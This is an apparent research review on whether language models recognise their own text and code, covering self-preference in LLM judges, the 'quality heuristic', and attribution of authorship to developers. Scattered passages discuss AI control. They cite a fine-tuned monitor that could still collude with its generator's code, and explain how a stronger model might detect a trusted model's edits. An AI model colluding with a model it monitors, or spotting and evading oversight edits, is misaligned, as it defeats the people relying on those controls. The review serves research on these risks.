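One judge, GPT-5.3-Codex, clearly outperformed every rule. It picked out Gemini 2.5 Flash's code from GPT-5's in 76.2% of pairs, compared with 52.9% for the best rule. It is a close relative of GPT-5, so it may have recognised GPT-5's style and assigned the remaining solution to Gemini. On normalized code its score fell to 57.8%, which isn't significant after correction, so most of what it recognised was probably in the documentation and names. GPT-5 also did slightly better than the best rule on one pair of models, but only because Codestral had left a stray marker from the answer template in 79 of its solutions. GPT-5 was right on 72.2% of those and on exactly half of the rest.

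Some judges scored far below 50%, which guessing can't explain. GPT-5.3-Codex had to find Claude Opus 4.6's code in pairs with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. Opus had written a docstring in only 7 of 257 solutions, so choosing the solution without a docstring identifies its code 98.4% of the time. GPT-5.3-Codex was right in only 20 of 257 pairs (7.8%). Reversing all its answers would have given 92.2%, so it could tell the two styles apart very well but usually attributed each to the wrong model.

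To check this reading, Barkhordar and Thapa compared a judge's answers when asked which solution in each pair was Opus's and, separately, which was Gemini's. The judge has divided the pair between the two models if it picks a different solution for each, even if it has them the wrong way round, but not if it picks the same solution for both.

| Judge | Authors | Both names right | Names swapped | Same solution for both names |
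|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | any | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 7.0% | 68.1% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Qwen3-Coder-Next, MiMo-V2-Pro | 29.0% | 44.0% | 27.0% |
| GPT-5 | Qwen3-Coder-Next, MiMo-V2-Pro | 26.2% | 43.7% | 30.2% |
| Grok-Code-Fast-1 | Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-V3 | 60.8% | 10.2% | 29.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-V3 | 7.1% | 2.7% | 90.2% |

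A general preference for documented code would put most pairs in the last column, as it did for Gemini. A judge that swaps the names must be treating them differently. GPT-5.3-Codex may have associated docstrings with Claude models, which is right for Haiku but not for Opus under this prompt. Or it may have attributed the more polished solution to the model it treated as stronger. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and the rerun on normalized code fits both. In the rerun, GPT-5.3-Codex was 39.2% accurate and attributed the longer solution to Opus in 60.5% of pairs, although Opus had written the longer one in only 27%.

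The inversion for Qwen3-Coder-Next and MiMo-V2-Pro is much weaker. Three judges scored between 39.7% and 43.3% in five runs, and four of those runs differ from chance after correction. No surface rule does better than 56.9% on this pair, so it's unclear what the judges were responding to.

The highest scores in this task came from the early prompt, in which the order of the names revealed the answer. With that prompt, GPT-5 identified DeepSeek's code 98.8% of the time when it was paired with Haiku's. Once the order of the names was independent of the order of the solutions, no judge scored above 81.6% on any pair.

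Two of the ten runs with the early prompt scored only 19.9% and 31.0%. Barkhordar and Thapa suggest that these judges applied the name-order shortcut backwards. A simpler possibility is that they chose the longer solution whichever name they were asked about, as Gemini did later. Both judges scored above 92% when asked about the other model in the same pair, which had the longer code.

### Claude Haiku's preference for its own code

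The blind quality task tests whether a model favours its own code when nobody tells it who the authors are. A model may choose its own solution because it really is better, so Barkhordar and Thapa had both authors judge the same pairs:

combined self-preference = (how often X chooses X's solution) − (how often Y chooses X's solution)

An opinion that both judges share cancels out. A neutral model also judged the pairs, which helps show which author the difference comes from.

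Only Claude Haiku's judgments of its own code against DeepSeek's showed a clear self-preference. Haiku chose its own solution 75.2% of the time, while DeepSeek chose Haiku's 64.2% of the time, for a combined self-preference of 11.0 points. Gemini, the neutral judge, chose Haiku's solution 63.4% of the time, so nearly all of the difference came from Haiku. Correctness doesn't explain the difference, which was 11.4 points on the pairs where both solutions passed the tests or both failed.

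Much of Haiku's preference for its own code was a preference for docstrings, even though the prompt told judges to disregard comments and formatting unless they affected correctness. When only one solution had a docstring, Haiku chose that solution 84% of the time. It also chose the solution with a docstring 76% of the time when it compared Gemini's code with DeepSeek's and neither solution was its own. Haiku showed no preference for its own code over Gemini's, which always had docstrings. On normalized code, Haiku no longer preferred its own solutions to DeepSeek's. It chose its own 47.8% of the time, and Gemini chose Haiku's 48.9% of the time.

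The choice of neutral judge can make a model appear to favour its own work, or hide that it does. When Haiku was the neutral judge of Gemini's and DeepSeek's code, DeepSeek appeared to favour itself by 11.4 points, even though it chose Gemini's solution 61.6% of the time. It looked biased only because Haiku chose Gemini's documented code even more often.

Other text in a program besides docstrings might influence a judge without changing what the program does. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025) describes six kinds of potential bias in code judges. They include trusting a comment that the author is an expert, accepting a comment that the code is correct, and reacting to random variable names, which might count for or against the code. A docstring is a less blatant case, in which a judge may give the code credit for a description of what it is supposed to do.

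### Finding edits in a model's own story

Zhu, Bassman and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Foreign Content in Self-Generated Text*, tested recognition within a single text. One model wrote a story, either the same model or another one changed part of it, and the first model then had to identify the changed part. Accuracy was consistently above the random baseline across six frontier models and 36,000 stories.

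The margin above it depended on which model made the edits and which model looked for them. Model A could be good at finding model B's edits while B was worse at finding A's. Edits were harder to find in longer stories, and hardest to find near the beginning or end of a story.

This task resembles the pairwise format more than the individual one, since the model can compare the edit with the unedited part of the story. That may help explain why the models beat chance. It also means a model can succeed without recognizing its own style. A reader who had never seen the author's work could notice that one sentence didn't match those around it, or that it broke the plot. It would be stronger evidence of self-recognition if a model found edits in its own stories more reliably than other models found the same edits.

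### Short programs, small models and no training

Barkhordar and Thapa's core models wrote MBPP solutions averaging 7 to 20 lines, much less code than a reviewer or monitor usually sees. Longer programs would contain more design decisions and might give an untrained judge more to recognise. GPT-5 was the only flagship among the core models. Claude Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4 Fast are small or fast versions, and DeepSeek-V3 is an older open-weight model.

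The near-chance results also apply only to models without special training. Barkhordar and Thapa cite experiments by Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) in which a monitor fine-tuned to recognise its generator's code could still collude effectively with the generator after the comments were removed.

Untrained models can do far better in other conditions. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) asked models to identify the source of stories, news articles and op-eds by 34 language models, without a list of candidates. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the right developer for 99.8% of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. The study used prose and newer models, and it asked for detailed observations and reasoning with each answer. Any of these differences could have raised the scores.

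The question was also easier in one respect, because any model from the right developer counted as correct. Fable 5.2 named the exact model for only 10.7% of the texts, and for one of the 1,792 written by models released in 2026. Its near-perfect score for developers therefore doesn't show that a model can tell its own prose from that of another model from the same developer.

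## Claiming the better text as one's own

Some models claim the longer, better documented program as their own. This quality heuristic is a wider problem for research on self-recognition because it can make a strong writer appear to recognise its own text. Researchers have disagreed since 2024 about how much of the measured ability it explains.

### How the dispute began

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B summarise news articles in one sentence of at most 30 words (for the XSUM dataset) or in three or four short lines (for CNN/DailyMail). Each model was then shown one of its own summaries alongside one by another model or a human, and had to pick its own. GPT-4 was right 73.5% of the time without any training for the task, while the other two models were close to 50%. All three were best at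 telling their own summaries from human ones, so GPT-4's score partly measures how well it separates AI text from human text.

Panickssery and colleagues also measured which summaries the models preferred. GPT-4's average preference for its own summary was 71% on XSUM and 91% on CNN/DailyMail, again with human summaries among the alternatives. People preferred GPT-4's summaries less strongly, choosing them over GPT-3.5's 57% of the time and over Llama 2's 63% of the time. The researchers proposed that models prefer their own text because they recognise it.

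Their figures also fit the opposite explanation, that a model claims a text as its own because it prefers that text. GPT-4's average recognition scores, 67% and 75% on the two datasets, were both lower than its preference scores, so it would have done at least as well by claiming whichever summary it preferred. The weaker models' failures fit too, since Llama 2 couldn't tell its summaries from either GPT model's, and GPT-3.5 struggled to tell its own from GPT-4's. Slightly against this explanation, GPT-4 found Llama 2's summaries no easier to tell from its own than GPT-3.5's, although people rated Llama 2's lower.

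Davidson and colleagues (2024) first proposed the quality heuristic after finding, as *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) puts it, that models "simply selected what they perceived as the 'best' answer". Later results were mixed. Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) reported that Llama 3 8B Instruct could pick out its own text on several tasks, but that its accuracy fell when they made the texts equally long. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) notes that the version without post-training did poorly in their tests. Bai and colleagues found that ten newer models identified the exact author of a text at close to the 10% chance level, and that most of them almost never claimed a text as their own.

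### The same models in different formats

St. Amand and colleagues tested whether these studies disagreed because they had asked the question in different ways. They collected answers from 21 models to 250 prompts: 100 for open-ended chat, and 50 each for programming problems, sensitive safety questions and summaries of WikiHow articles. The models then judged their own and one another's answers, replying with a single digit.

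The test had four versions. The judge saw either one answer or two, placed either in the user's message or in the judge's own earlier turns. When the text was in its own turns, the prompt included a warning that another model's text might have replaced the judge's. This setup resembles trusted editing, a safety measure in which a trusted model rewrites the output of a model that might be trying to cause harm. The second model then sees the rewritten text as something it said itself. Thirteen models completed all four versions.

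Models typically scored higher on pairs than on single texts, and their scores varied much more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 scored about 80% or more on pairs in every domain, and Qwen 3.0 80B reached about 95% on the WikiHow summaries. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite scored significantly below chance on pairs in several domains. On single texts, most models scored close to 50%. Qwen 3.0 80B dropped from third place to twelfth and Gemini 2.5 Pro from first to eighth, while Opus 4.1 still scored high in every domain except programming.

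Placing the answers among the judge's own earlier turns lowered typical accuracy and narrowed the range. This is a little surprising, because one might expect a model to do better when the text appears where its own output normally would.

These differences partly explain the dispute. Panickssery and colleagues' main result came from pairs that included human text, whereas Bai and colleagues showed one text at a time and used only text written by models. Even in 2024, when GPT-4 was shown one summary at a time, its average confidence that the text was its own never exceeded 20% for any author, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 averaged over 70% for every author.

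### What a judge without self-knowledge would score

To measure the quality heuristic, St. Amand and colleagues compared accuracy with the Elo gap, the judge's Arena score minus the author's. Accuracy rose with the gap in all four versions of the test, from below chance against much stronger authors to nearly perfect against much weaker ones. The gap explained 23% to 34% of the variation (R²) in a judge's accuracy within a domain.

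A simple example shows how large this effect could be without any self-recognition. Suppose a judge claims whichever text an Arena voter would prefer. The Elo formula gives its expected accuracy:

accuracy = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−gap ÷ 400))

If the other author were rated 200 points lower, voters would prefer the judge's text about 76% of the time, so the judge would score 76%, compared with 24% if the other author were rated 200 points higher. The second column of the table applies the same formula to other gaps, and the third gives values from the straight line that St. Amand and colleagues fitted to their results for pairs in the user's message.

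| Judge's Elo minus author's Elo | Judge that picks the voters' favourite | Fitted line for the real judges |
|---|---|---|
| −200 | 24% | 30% |
| −100 | 36% | 45% |
| 0 | 50% | 60% |
| +100 | 64% | 75% |
| +200 | 76% | 90% |

The two columns rise at almost the same rate. The imaginary judge gains 12 to 14 percentage points per 100 Elo points, and the real judges gain 15. The real judges score 6 to 14 percentage points higher at every gap. This difference may be evidence of self-recognition, but some of it could exist because the imaginary judge is as inconsistent as an individual voter. A judge that reliably picked what most voters prefer would have a steeper curve, although it would still score 50% at a gap of zero.

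In the other versions, the fitted gain per 100 points was smaller, at 9 points for pairs in the judge's own earlier turns and 5 or 6 points for single texts. The single-text figures look lower partly because half of balanced accuracy is the judge's acceptance rate for its own texts, which doesn't depend on who the other author is. Only the other half can change with the gap. Doubling the figures to allow for this gives 10 to 12 points, so the heuristic seems to affect single texts nearly as much as pairs.

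More direct evidence comes from matching prompts about authorship and quality. When models compared pairs of texts, the rates at which they chose their own under the two prompts were closely related, with R² between 0.61 and 0.89 depending on the domain. The relationship was weaker for single texts, where the quality prompt asked whether the answer met the model's own standards, and R² ranged from 0.04 to 0.75. This doesn't necessarily mean that the models relied less on quality, because the single-text scores were closer to 50%, which leaves less variation to correlate.

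The scores below 50% can show whether models claim text because they like it or like it because they recognise it, which a correlation can't. A model that claims the better text will attribute a stronger model's text to itself. A model that recognised its own text and therefore preferred it would not be expected to make this error.

The heuristic could matter for safety even if models have no self-knowledge. Trusted editing usually relies on a weaker model, because developers worry less about what it might do. The stronger model could notice the edits just because they are worse than the text around them.

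### What remains at equal ratings

If judges relied only on the quality that voters see, they should score 50% against authors with the same Elo score. St. Amand and colleagues' fit predicts a score above 50% for 21 of 23 judges on pairs in the user's message, and for 17 of them the whole 95% confidence interval is above 50%. On single texts in the user's message, it predicts a score above 50% for 19 of 23 judges, and the whole interval is above 50% for all 19. The table shows some of these predictions.

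| Judge | Elo | Pairs, user's message | Single text, user's message | Pairs, own earlier turns | Single text, own earlier turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.0 80B | 1402 | 78.4% | 51.4% | 71.9% | 51.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1448 | 75.0% | 51.4% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1447 | 72.2% | 61.5% | 79.2% | 54.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1211 | 64.3% | 55.4% | 56.8% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1413 | 53.0% | 60.1% | 52.4% | 49.3% |
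| DeepSeek 3.1 | 1418 | 51.5% | 49.9% | 50.2% | 49.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 1360 | 44.0% | 45.9% | 51.3% | 51.3% |
| Average of all judges tested | | 59.9% | 54.0% | 59.8% | 51.6% |

These are predictions from a regression, and many of them depend on an assumption that every judge is equally sensitive to the Elo gap. For pairs in the user's message, the calculation is:

predicted accuracy at equal Elo = average accuracy − 15 points × (average gap ÷ 100)

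A judge that guesses at random against authors rated on average 100 points above it would have an accuracy of 50% and an average gap of −100, so the formula would give 65%, which looks like self-recognition. Llama 3.1 8B's 64.3% could arise in a similar way. Every other rated model in the experiment was at least 82 points above it, so it never compared its own text with that of an equally rated model, and it scored below chance in several domains. It may just be worse than other judges at telling which text is better. The formula can also give too high a prediction for a strong judge that is more sensitive to quality than average, because it subtracts too little for the judge's easy wins over weaker authors.

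St. Amand and colleagues also ran an analysis that avoids this assumption, comparing only models within 20 Elo points of each other. Across all pairs, stronger models were better at self-recognition, with correlations between Elo and accuracy of 0.58 to 0.80 depending on the domain. Among closely matched models, the correlations fell to between 0.03 and 0.27. A few judges still did well, including Qwen 3.0 80B and Gemini 2.5 Pro on pairs of texts and Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4.1 on single texts. But each judge had few comparisons left, and a larger share of them were between models from the same developer, which may be unusually hard or easy to tell apart. St. Amand and colleagues call these results preliminary.

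A deeper problem with using Elo scores as the control is that they reflect voters' average preferences, which a model may not share. Suppose voters are evenly split between two models' answers, and one of the models has learned in post-training both to write in bullet points and to prefer them. It will usually judge its own answer to be better, claim it, and score well above 50% without recognizing the answer as its own. A fairer comparison would match texts on the judge's own preferences. The high correlations between the answers about authorship and about quality suggest that this would remove a good part of the remaining effect, at least for pairs.

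The best candidates for real self-recognition are therefore models that do well on single texts, where they can't choose the better of two. GPT-4.1 is the most interesting of these because its predicted accuracy at equal Elo is higher for single texts in the user's message than for pairs, and St. Amand and colleagues found no clear reason for its strong results on single chat answers. But its advantage disappears when the text is in its own earlier turn, so if it recognises its own style, it does so only in some formats.

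### Training a model to recognise its own text

Models can learn the task from relatively few examples. Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on pairs from 500 XSUM articles, and its average recognition score on other XSUM articles rose from 54% to 90%. On CNN/DailyMail, which wasn't in the training data, it rose from 48% to 74%. The researchers report that Llama 2 also exceeded 90% after training on 500 examples, but their detailed results show average scores of only 45% to 79%.

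St. Amand and colleagues trained three small models (Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 3.0 30B) on one version of the test at a time and tested them on the others. After training on chat answers, Qwen improved by 50 to 56 percentage points on the pair formats it hadn't been trained on. GPT-OSS gained only 2 to 7 points on pairs and nothing on single texts. Transfer between domains was less reliable. Training on other domains raised Llama's accuracy on the safety questions by an average of 54 points but lowered Qwen's by 28.

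When the training works, a model seems to learn from the labelled examples which signal marks its own text, just as a classifier learns from such examples.

Training for recognition also made some models favour their own text more. In Panickssery and colleagues' experiment, GPT-3.5's preference for its own XSUM summaries rose from 58% to 90%, almost exactly in step with its recognition score. St. Amand and colleagues used their trained models as judges in AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a language model ranks answers to 805 instructions. After training on chat pairs, GPT-OSS ranked its own answers 0.76 places higher on average, and Qwen ranked its own 0.45 places higher. Llama ranked its own answers lower in five of seven training conditions.

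Control experiments by Panickssery and colleagues suggest that a model's recognition of its own text and its preference for that text can change together even if recognition doesn't cause the preference. They trained another copy of GPT-3.5 to pick the longer of two CNN/DailyMail summaries. Its recognition score on that dataset dropped from 48% to 17%, and its preference for its own summaries dropped from 43% to 19%. Training a copy to pick the summary with more vowels had a similar effect. Neither copy had been taught anything about authorship or quality. They had apparently learned to pick a certain kind of summary and kept doing so when the question changed, which was easy because all the prompts had a similar layout and asked for "1" or "2".

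Panickssery and colleagues note that the control models fall on the same line as those trained for recognition, and take this as support for a link between recognition and preference. The link is real, but it may only mean that training a model on one question changes its answers to another. A model trained to choose its own text could come to prefer that text without recognizing it as its own.

St. Amand and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by training models to identify another model's text as their own. GPT-OSS 20B, trained to claim Qwen's answers, ranked them 1.14 places higher in AlpacaEval. Qwen, trained to claim the answers of the larger GPT-OSS 120B, ranked them 0.33 places higher. They argue that preference would follow the new target if models favoured text they believed was their own, but not if training had only made them better at telling styles apart. The result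 does rule out a general improvement in telling styles apart as the explanation, but it leaves open the simpler one that the models learned to favour a particular style and carried that habit into the ranking task.

### Self-preference without self-recognition

Other evidence about self-preference also weakens the case that GPT-4 recognised its summaries. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, point out that a judge may vote for its own bad answer simply because the question is too hard for it. They took cases in which the judge's answer was wrong or inferior and measured how often it chose that answer over a better one. Then they swapped in another model's answer that was also wrong or inferior, and measured again. Only the difference between the two counts as self-preference:

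self-preference = (vote for own inferior answer) − (vote for another model's inferior answer)

Across 37,448 comparisons, 89.6% of the apparent self-preference also appeared for other models' answers. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the news summary experiment, GPT-4 gave its own inferior XSUM summaries an average vote of 47%, compared with about 70% for other models' inferior summaries. GPT-4 therefore showed no favouritism towards itself in the kind of test that had first suggested such a bias. This comparison rests on 104 summaries, and GPT-5 decided which ones were inferior, so it is better evidence against a large self-preference than for a bias against its own summaries. Some self-preference remained elsewhere. On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, Qwen2.5 72B chose its own wrong answers 19 points more often than other models' wrong answers.

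Telling a judge who wrote each text is another way to test whether authorship matters. Panickssery and colleagues added author labels to the XSUM summaries, and correct labels barely changed GPT-4's preference for its own (73%, up from 71% without labels). Swapped labels reduced it to 32%, so GPT-4 did respond to being told a summary was its own. On CNN/DailyMail, though, it chose its own summary 89% of the time even with the wrong label. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), all eight judges ranked their own medical answers higher than outside judges did, and revealing who wrote each answer reduced this bias by about 8%. Recognition can't be the main cause there unless the judges already recognized their own answers, or restrained their preference once they saw the labels.

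*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) seems to show the opposite, because its judges favoured their own outputs more strongly when they also identified those outputs as their own. But a judge using the quality heuristic would produce the same result, because it would both claim and overrate the outputs it perceives as better.

### Whether perceived quality is style or substance

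An answer can look better because it is correct and thorough or because it is long and neatly laid out. Arena voters respond to both, so a relationship between accuracy and Elo can't show which of them a judge is using. St. Amand and colleagues did not control for length or correctness.

For short programs, the evidence points mostly to style. Barkhordar and Thapa found that a judge was usually more accurate when its own solution was longer, even against the same opponent. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, picked its own code over GPT-5's 50.6% of the time when its own was longer and 22.2% when it wasn't. Most scores also moved towards chance on normalized code, which wouldn't have happened if the judges had been claiming the correct solution as their own.

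The prose experiments are harder to interpret. Panickssery and colleagues limited XSUM summaries to 30 words and standardised their punctuation and initial capitals, so GPT-4 must have relied mainly on wording or on which facts a summary included, rather than on layout or length. The WikiHow prompt used by St. Amand and colleagues asked for "a very long and detailed, single-paragraph summary", which gave models plenty of room to differ in length. Length may largely explain Qwen 3.0 80B's 95% on that task, though nobody has shown this.

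Roytburg and colleagues suggest that the self-preference remaining on MMLU may come from a preference, acquired in post-training, for certain ways of arguing. If so, even a preference for a well-reasoned answer would be partly about style. A cleaner test would pair a judge's own plain but correct answer with another model's polished but wrong one. If the judge claimed the wrong answer as its own, that would be strong evidence that it was relying on style, provided that it could tell which answer was correct.

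### Newer flagship models

The strongest judges in St. Amand and colleagues' experiment date from 2025. Desai and colleagues gave newer flagship models a related task, naming a text's developer without a list of candidates. Their results don't look like the product of the quality heuristic, which would tend to make a model attribute good writing to its own developer and bad writing to others. Gemini 4 Argon recognised Google's op-eds partly by their "stock idioms and clichés". It also attributed 93% of the texts by Kimi K2, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, to Anthropic's Claude rather than to Google.

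Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 also described each developer's style similarly, so they seem to share a general knowledge of how models write, which may be enough for a high score. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) similarly found that when frontier models predicted their own behaviour, the predictions fitted smaller models' behaviour about as well, which suggests the frontier models were drawing on knowledge of AI assistants in general.

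Even so, a flagship model that can identify the developer from the style of a single text might judge by quality instead when it has to choose between its own answer and one by a closely related model.

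## Naming another model from reputation and training exposure

A model can name the author of a text only if it has learned what that author's writing is like and which name goes with it. It may learn the style without the correct name. GPT-5.3-Codex could separate Claude Opus 4.6's code from Gemini's but usually swapped the names. Training data may also include a lot about another model, such as news and benchmark results, but little text by it. The model then has to infer the other's style from its reputation, such as being strong, small or Chinese.

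### Ten candidates, two favourite names

Bai and colleagues had ten models each write 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500, on subjects such as remote work and renewable energy. Every model then read all the texts and picked each one's author from a list of the ten. The models were right 10.3% of the time at one length and 10.9% at the other, where chance is 10%. Bai and colleagues report the 10.3% for the short texts in their introduction but for the long texts in their results section. The p-values in their appendix fit the introduction's version.

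Their significance tests also use a sample size of 1,000 for each set, although ten judges each judged 1,000 texts, giving 10,000 answers. With the larger count, 10.9% might differ significantly from 10%, but it would still be less than one percentage point better than guessing.

GPT and Claude models had written 40% of the texts but received 94.0% of the guesses on short texts and 97.7% on long ones. GPT-4.1 was the most common answer overall, though Grok 4 tended to guess Claude. GPT-4.1 always answered "GPT-4.1", so its perfect score on its own texts is little evidence that it could recognise them. Only five of the ten models ever named themselves on the short texts, and four did on the long ones.

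This preference only partly explains the low scores. A judge that correctly named the author of every GPT and Claude text, and got everything else wrong, would have scored 40%. The actual judges scored about 10%, so they also failed to tell which texts the GPT and Claude models had written. Telling the judges beforehand that the author was one of the ten models made little difference.

### "High quality, so GPT or Claude"

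Bai and colleagues looked for the cause in the reasoning traces of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4.5. In these traces, the judges often placed GPT, Claude and sometimes Gemini in a top tier and linked good writing to that tier. They were applying the quality heuristic to other models' names, reasoning that good text probably came from GPT or Claude because they considered those the best models.

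The models also used parts of a name as evidence, without describing how the particular model writes. In one trace, GLM guessed that a "flash" model "might prioritize speed over depth", and other traces described GPT-4.1-mini as less sophisticated. Claude predicted that Chinese models would have "slightly different patterns" but did not identify any.

GPT-5 sometimes noticed specific features of a text. In one case it attributed the construction "not merely X but Y" to Claude, but Gemini had written the text. The phrase was a good clue to Gemini, which used "not merely" more than any other model across the 500-word texts, while Claude used it much less. In another trace, GPT-5 ruled out its own name because GPT-5 "isn't released yet". Training data usually ends before a model's release, so a model may never have read about itself under its final name.

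A reasoning trace doesn't always reflect what determined the answer. Familiarity would also produce much the same guesses as quality, since GPT and Claude are among the most discussed models. The popularity of GPT-4.1 as a guess suggests that familiarity mattered, because a judge going by quality alone should have preferred GPT-5, provided it had information about GPT-5.

Bai and colleagues argue that the judges had enough information to succeed, because most could match a given model name to its family. But a name like "claude-sonnet-4" includes the family name, so a model can pass that test without having learned anything about Claude's writing.

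### Five families and three kinds of cue

Choi and colleagues found what looks like much better recognition. They used nine models from five families: two each from GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Llama, and one from Mistral. Each model judged the others' answers and its own, choosing a family or "Cannot Identify". The answers covered three kinds of cue, with 100 items from each of six datasets:

- reasoning patterns, in maths solutions and code
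- linguistic style, in news summaries and chat replies
- expressed preferences, in answers about moral situations and elections

The prompt told the judge which kind of cue to analyse. The main measure was the F1 score, which combines recall (the share of a family's texts that the judge finds) with precision (the share of its answers naming that family that are correct):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

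Choi and colleagues conclude that models reliably identify their own family. However, a judge can get a similar F1 score without reading the text. If a GPT model always answers "GPT", its recall is 100% and its precision is 2/9, because two of the nine authors are GPT models. Its F1 is then 0.36. The last column of the table gives the score for this strategy.

| Judge's family | Own-family F1, maths | Own-family F1, news summaries | Own-family F1, elections | Always naming its own family |
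|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Claude | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Llama | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| DeepSeek | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.36 |
| Mistral | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

The results for individual models also suggest that much of the own-family advantage comes from models' tendency to give their own name. Llama 3.3 70B correctly labelled 99% and 100% of the news summaries by the two Llama models, but at most 2% of those by any other model. In one example, it attributed a Claude summary to Llama because it was "concise and informative", which describes almost any competent summary. DeepSeek R1 correctly attributed the same text to Claude, citing its extreme formality.

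Accuracy averaged 20% over all judges, authors and datasets, which is what guessing among five families would give. A judge that ignored the text could average at most 22%, by always naming a family with two models. The clearest sign of real recognition was Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 37% average on code, the only one of the 54 combinations of judge and dataset above 26%. It identified 82% to 88% of the Claude solutions, 46% to 79% of the GPT solutions and 33% of Mistral's.

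The comparison between kinds of cue has a similar problem. Choi and colleagues report that other families recognise GPT mostly by its style and reasoning, and that expressed preferences matter more for Claude. But DeepSeek-V3 correctly labelled 91% and 100% of the two Claude models' answers about moral situations, but no more than 4% of any other model's. On news summaries, it correctly labelled 93% and 96% of the GPT models' texts and no more than 4% of any other model's. It seems to have associated moral questions with Claude and summaries with GPT, whichever model wrote the text.

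Reasoning models did somewhat better at recognising other families, with F1 scores 0.02 to 0.065 higher than those of non-reasoning models from the same developer. Choi and colleagues suggest that reasoning models may detect subtler patterns or have more recent training data. More recent data can't explain the difference between DeepSeek's two models, which have the same listed cutoff.

### Before and after the knowledge cutoff

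A model's knowledge cutoff is the date its training data ends. If another model came out later, the training data can't contain text by that model or descriptions of it. Choi and colleagues report 33.8% accuracy when the author model was released before the judge model's cutoff, and 14.9% when it was released after. They conclude that exposure to a model's style during training is a major factor in recognising it.

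Their detailed results suggest that a model family's fame matters more than the date. Four of the judges (DeepSeek R1 and V3, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) have listed cutoffs between July and October 2024. The table shows their average accuracy across the six datasets for five models from other families.

| Author | Released | Average accuracy of the four judges |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | May 2024 | 6% |
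| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | 2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2024 | 2% |
| o4-mini | April 2025 | 35% |

The judges did only nine points better on the GPT model they could have encountered in training than on the one they couldn't. The release date made no difference for Llama. GPT-4o-mini also came out in the same month as three of the judges' training cutoffs, which left little time for its text to enter the training data. The judges may have known the GPT style from earlier models, or guessed "GPT" because it was the best-known name.

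The release date matters more when the judge has to name an exact version. Desai and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 named the exact model for about half of the texts by three models from before mid-2025, but for none of the texts by 24 models released in 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 named the exact model for 64% of the texts by the three older models. When these judges got the version wrong, they tended to name an older model from the same developer. Opus 5.5 still recognised the developer in nearly every text by GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon, both released after it. A developer's style evidently persists from one version to the next, so a judge can recognise it without knowing the latest model's name.

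Exposure can be measured more directly for human authors. Desai and colleagues asked models to name the Reddit user behind a comment. Fable 5.2 succeeded on 2% of comments by inactive users and 69% of those by users with over 500 posts and comments in the same forum that year. The researchers also asked judges in advance to rate how well they knew various writers. Opus 5.5 and Argon identified 58% to 61% of texts by the writers they rated most familiar, but 1% to 4% of texts by those they rated unknown.

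### Famous developers and everyone else

The newest judges still often wrongly guess prominent names, a preference that Bai and colleagues found in 2025, but the best judges now also recognize the styles of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models. Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Argon identified almost all texts from these three developers' models, but only 35%, 20% and 12%, respectively, of texts from eight other developers. GPT-6.1 Sol identified 59% of texts from the three and 0.2% of the rest, mostly answering "OpenAI" or "Anthropic".

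When a judge names a developer, its answer is therefore less reliable than the 98% suggests. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google wrote about 38% of the texts. If Opus 5.5 named one of these three every time it misidentified another developer's text, only about 43% of its answers naming them would be correct.

A judge may name the wrong developer because it doesn't recognise the author and guesses a famous name, or because the author writes like the famous model. Desai and colleagues tried to separate these causes by counting the traits that judges cited. Opus 5.5 and Argon attributed most texts by Moonshot's Kimi K2 to Claude but mentioned few of Claude's distinctive traits, which suggests they were guessing a famous name. For the later Kimi K3, both cited Claude's dry wit, and each cited other habits of Claude's, such as ending on a quotation or putting spaces around dashes.

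Fable 5.2 provides better evidence that K3 resembles Claude. It attributed 93% of Kimi K2.5's texts and 77% of Kimi K2.6's to Moonshot, but nearly all of K3's to Claude. A separate statistical analysis of style found the same shift. Both results fit Anthropic's public accusation that Moonshot had distilled Claude, but a judge's attribution can't establish how Moonshot trained K3.

### Why the two 2025 studies seem to disagree

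Bai and colleagues report that judge models almost always fail to name the model that wrote a text, while Choi and colleagues report that judges reliably recognize text from their own family. Much of this difference comes from scoring. Bai and colleagues required judges to pick the exact model from a list of ten, and report accuracy over all the models that wrote texts. Choi and colleagues required only the family and report F1 for one family at a time, a score that a judge can match by always naming its own family. When averaged over all the models that wrote texts, both sets of results are close to chance.

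Choi and colleagues also tested exact names by showing Claude 3.7 Sonnet code from four models released before its cutoff. It named the right family in 3% to 42% of cases and the exact model in 0% to 26%, depending on which model wrote the code. But when Bai and colleagues asked only for the family in a small preliminary experiment, they saw no improvement.

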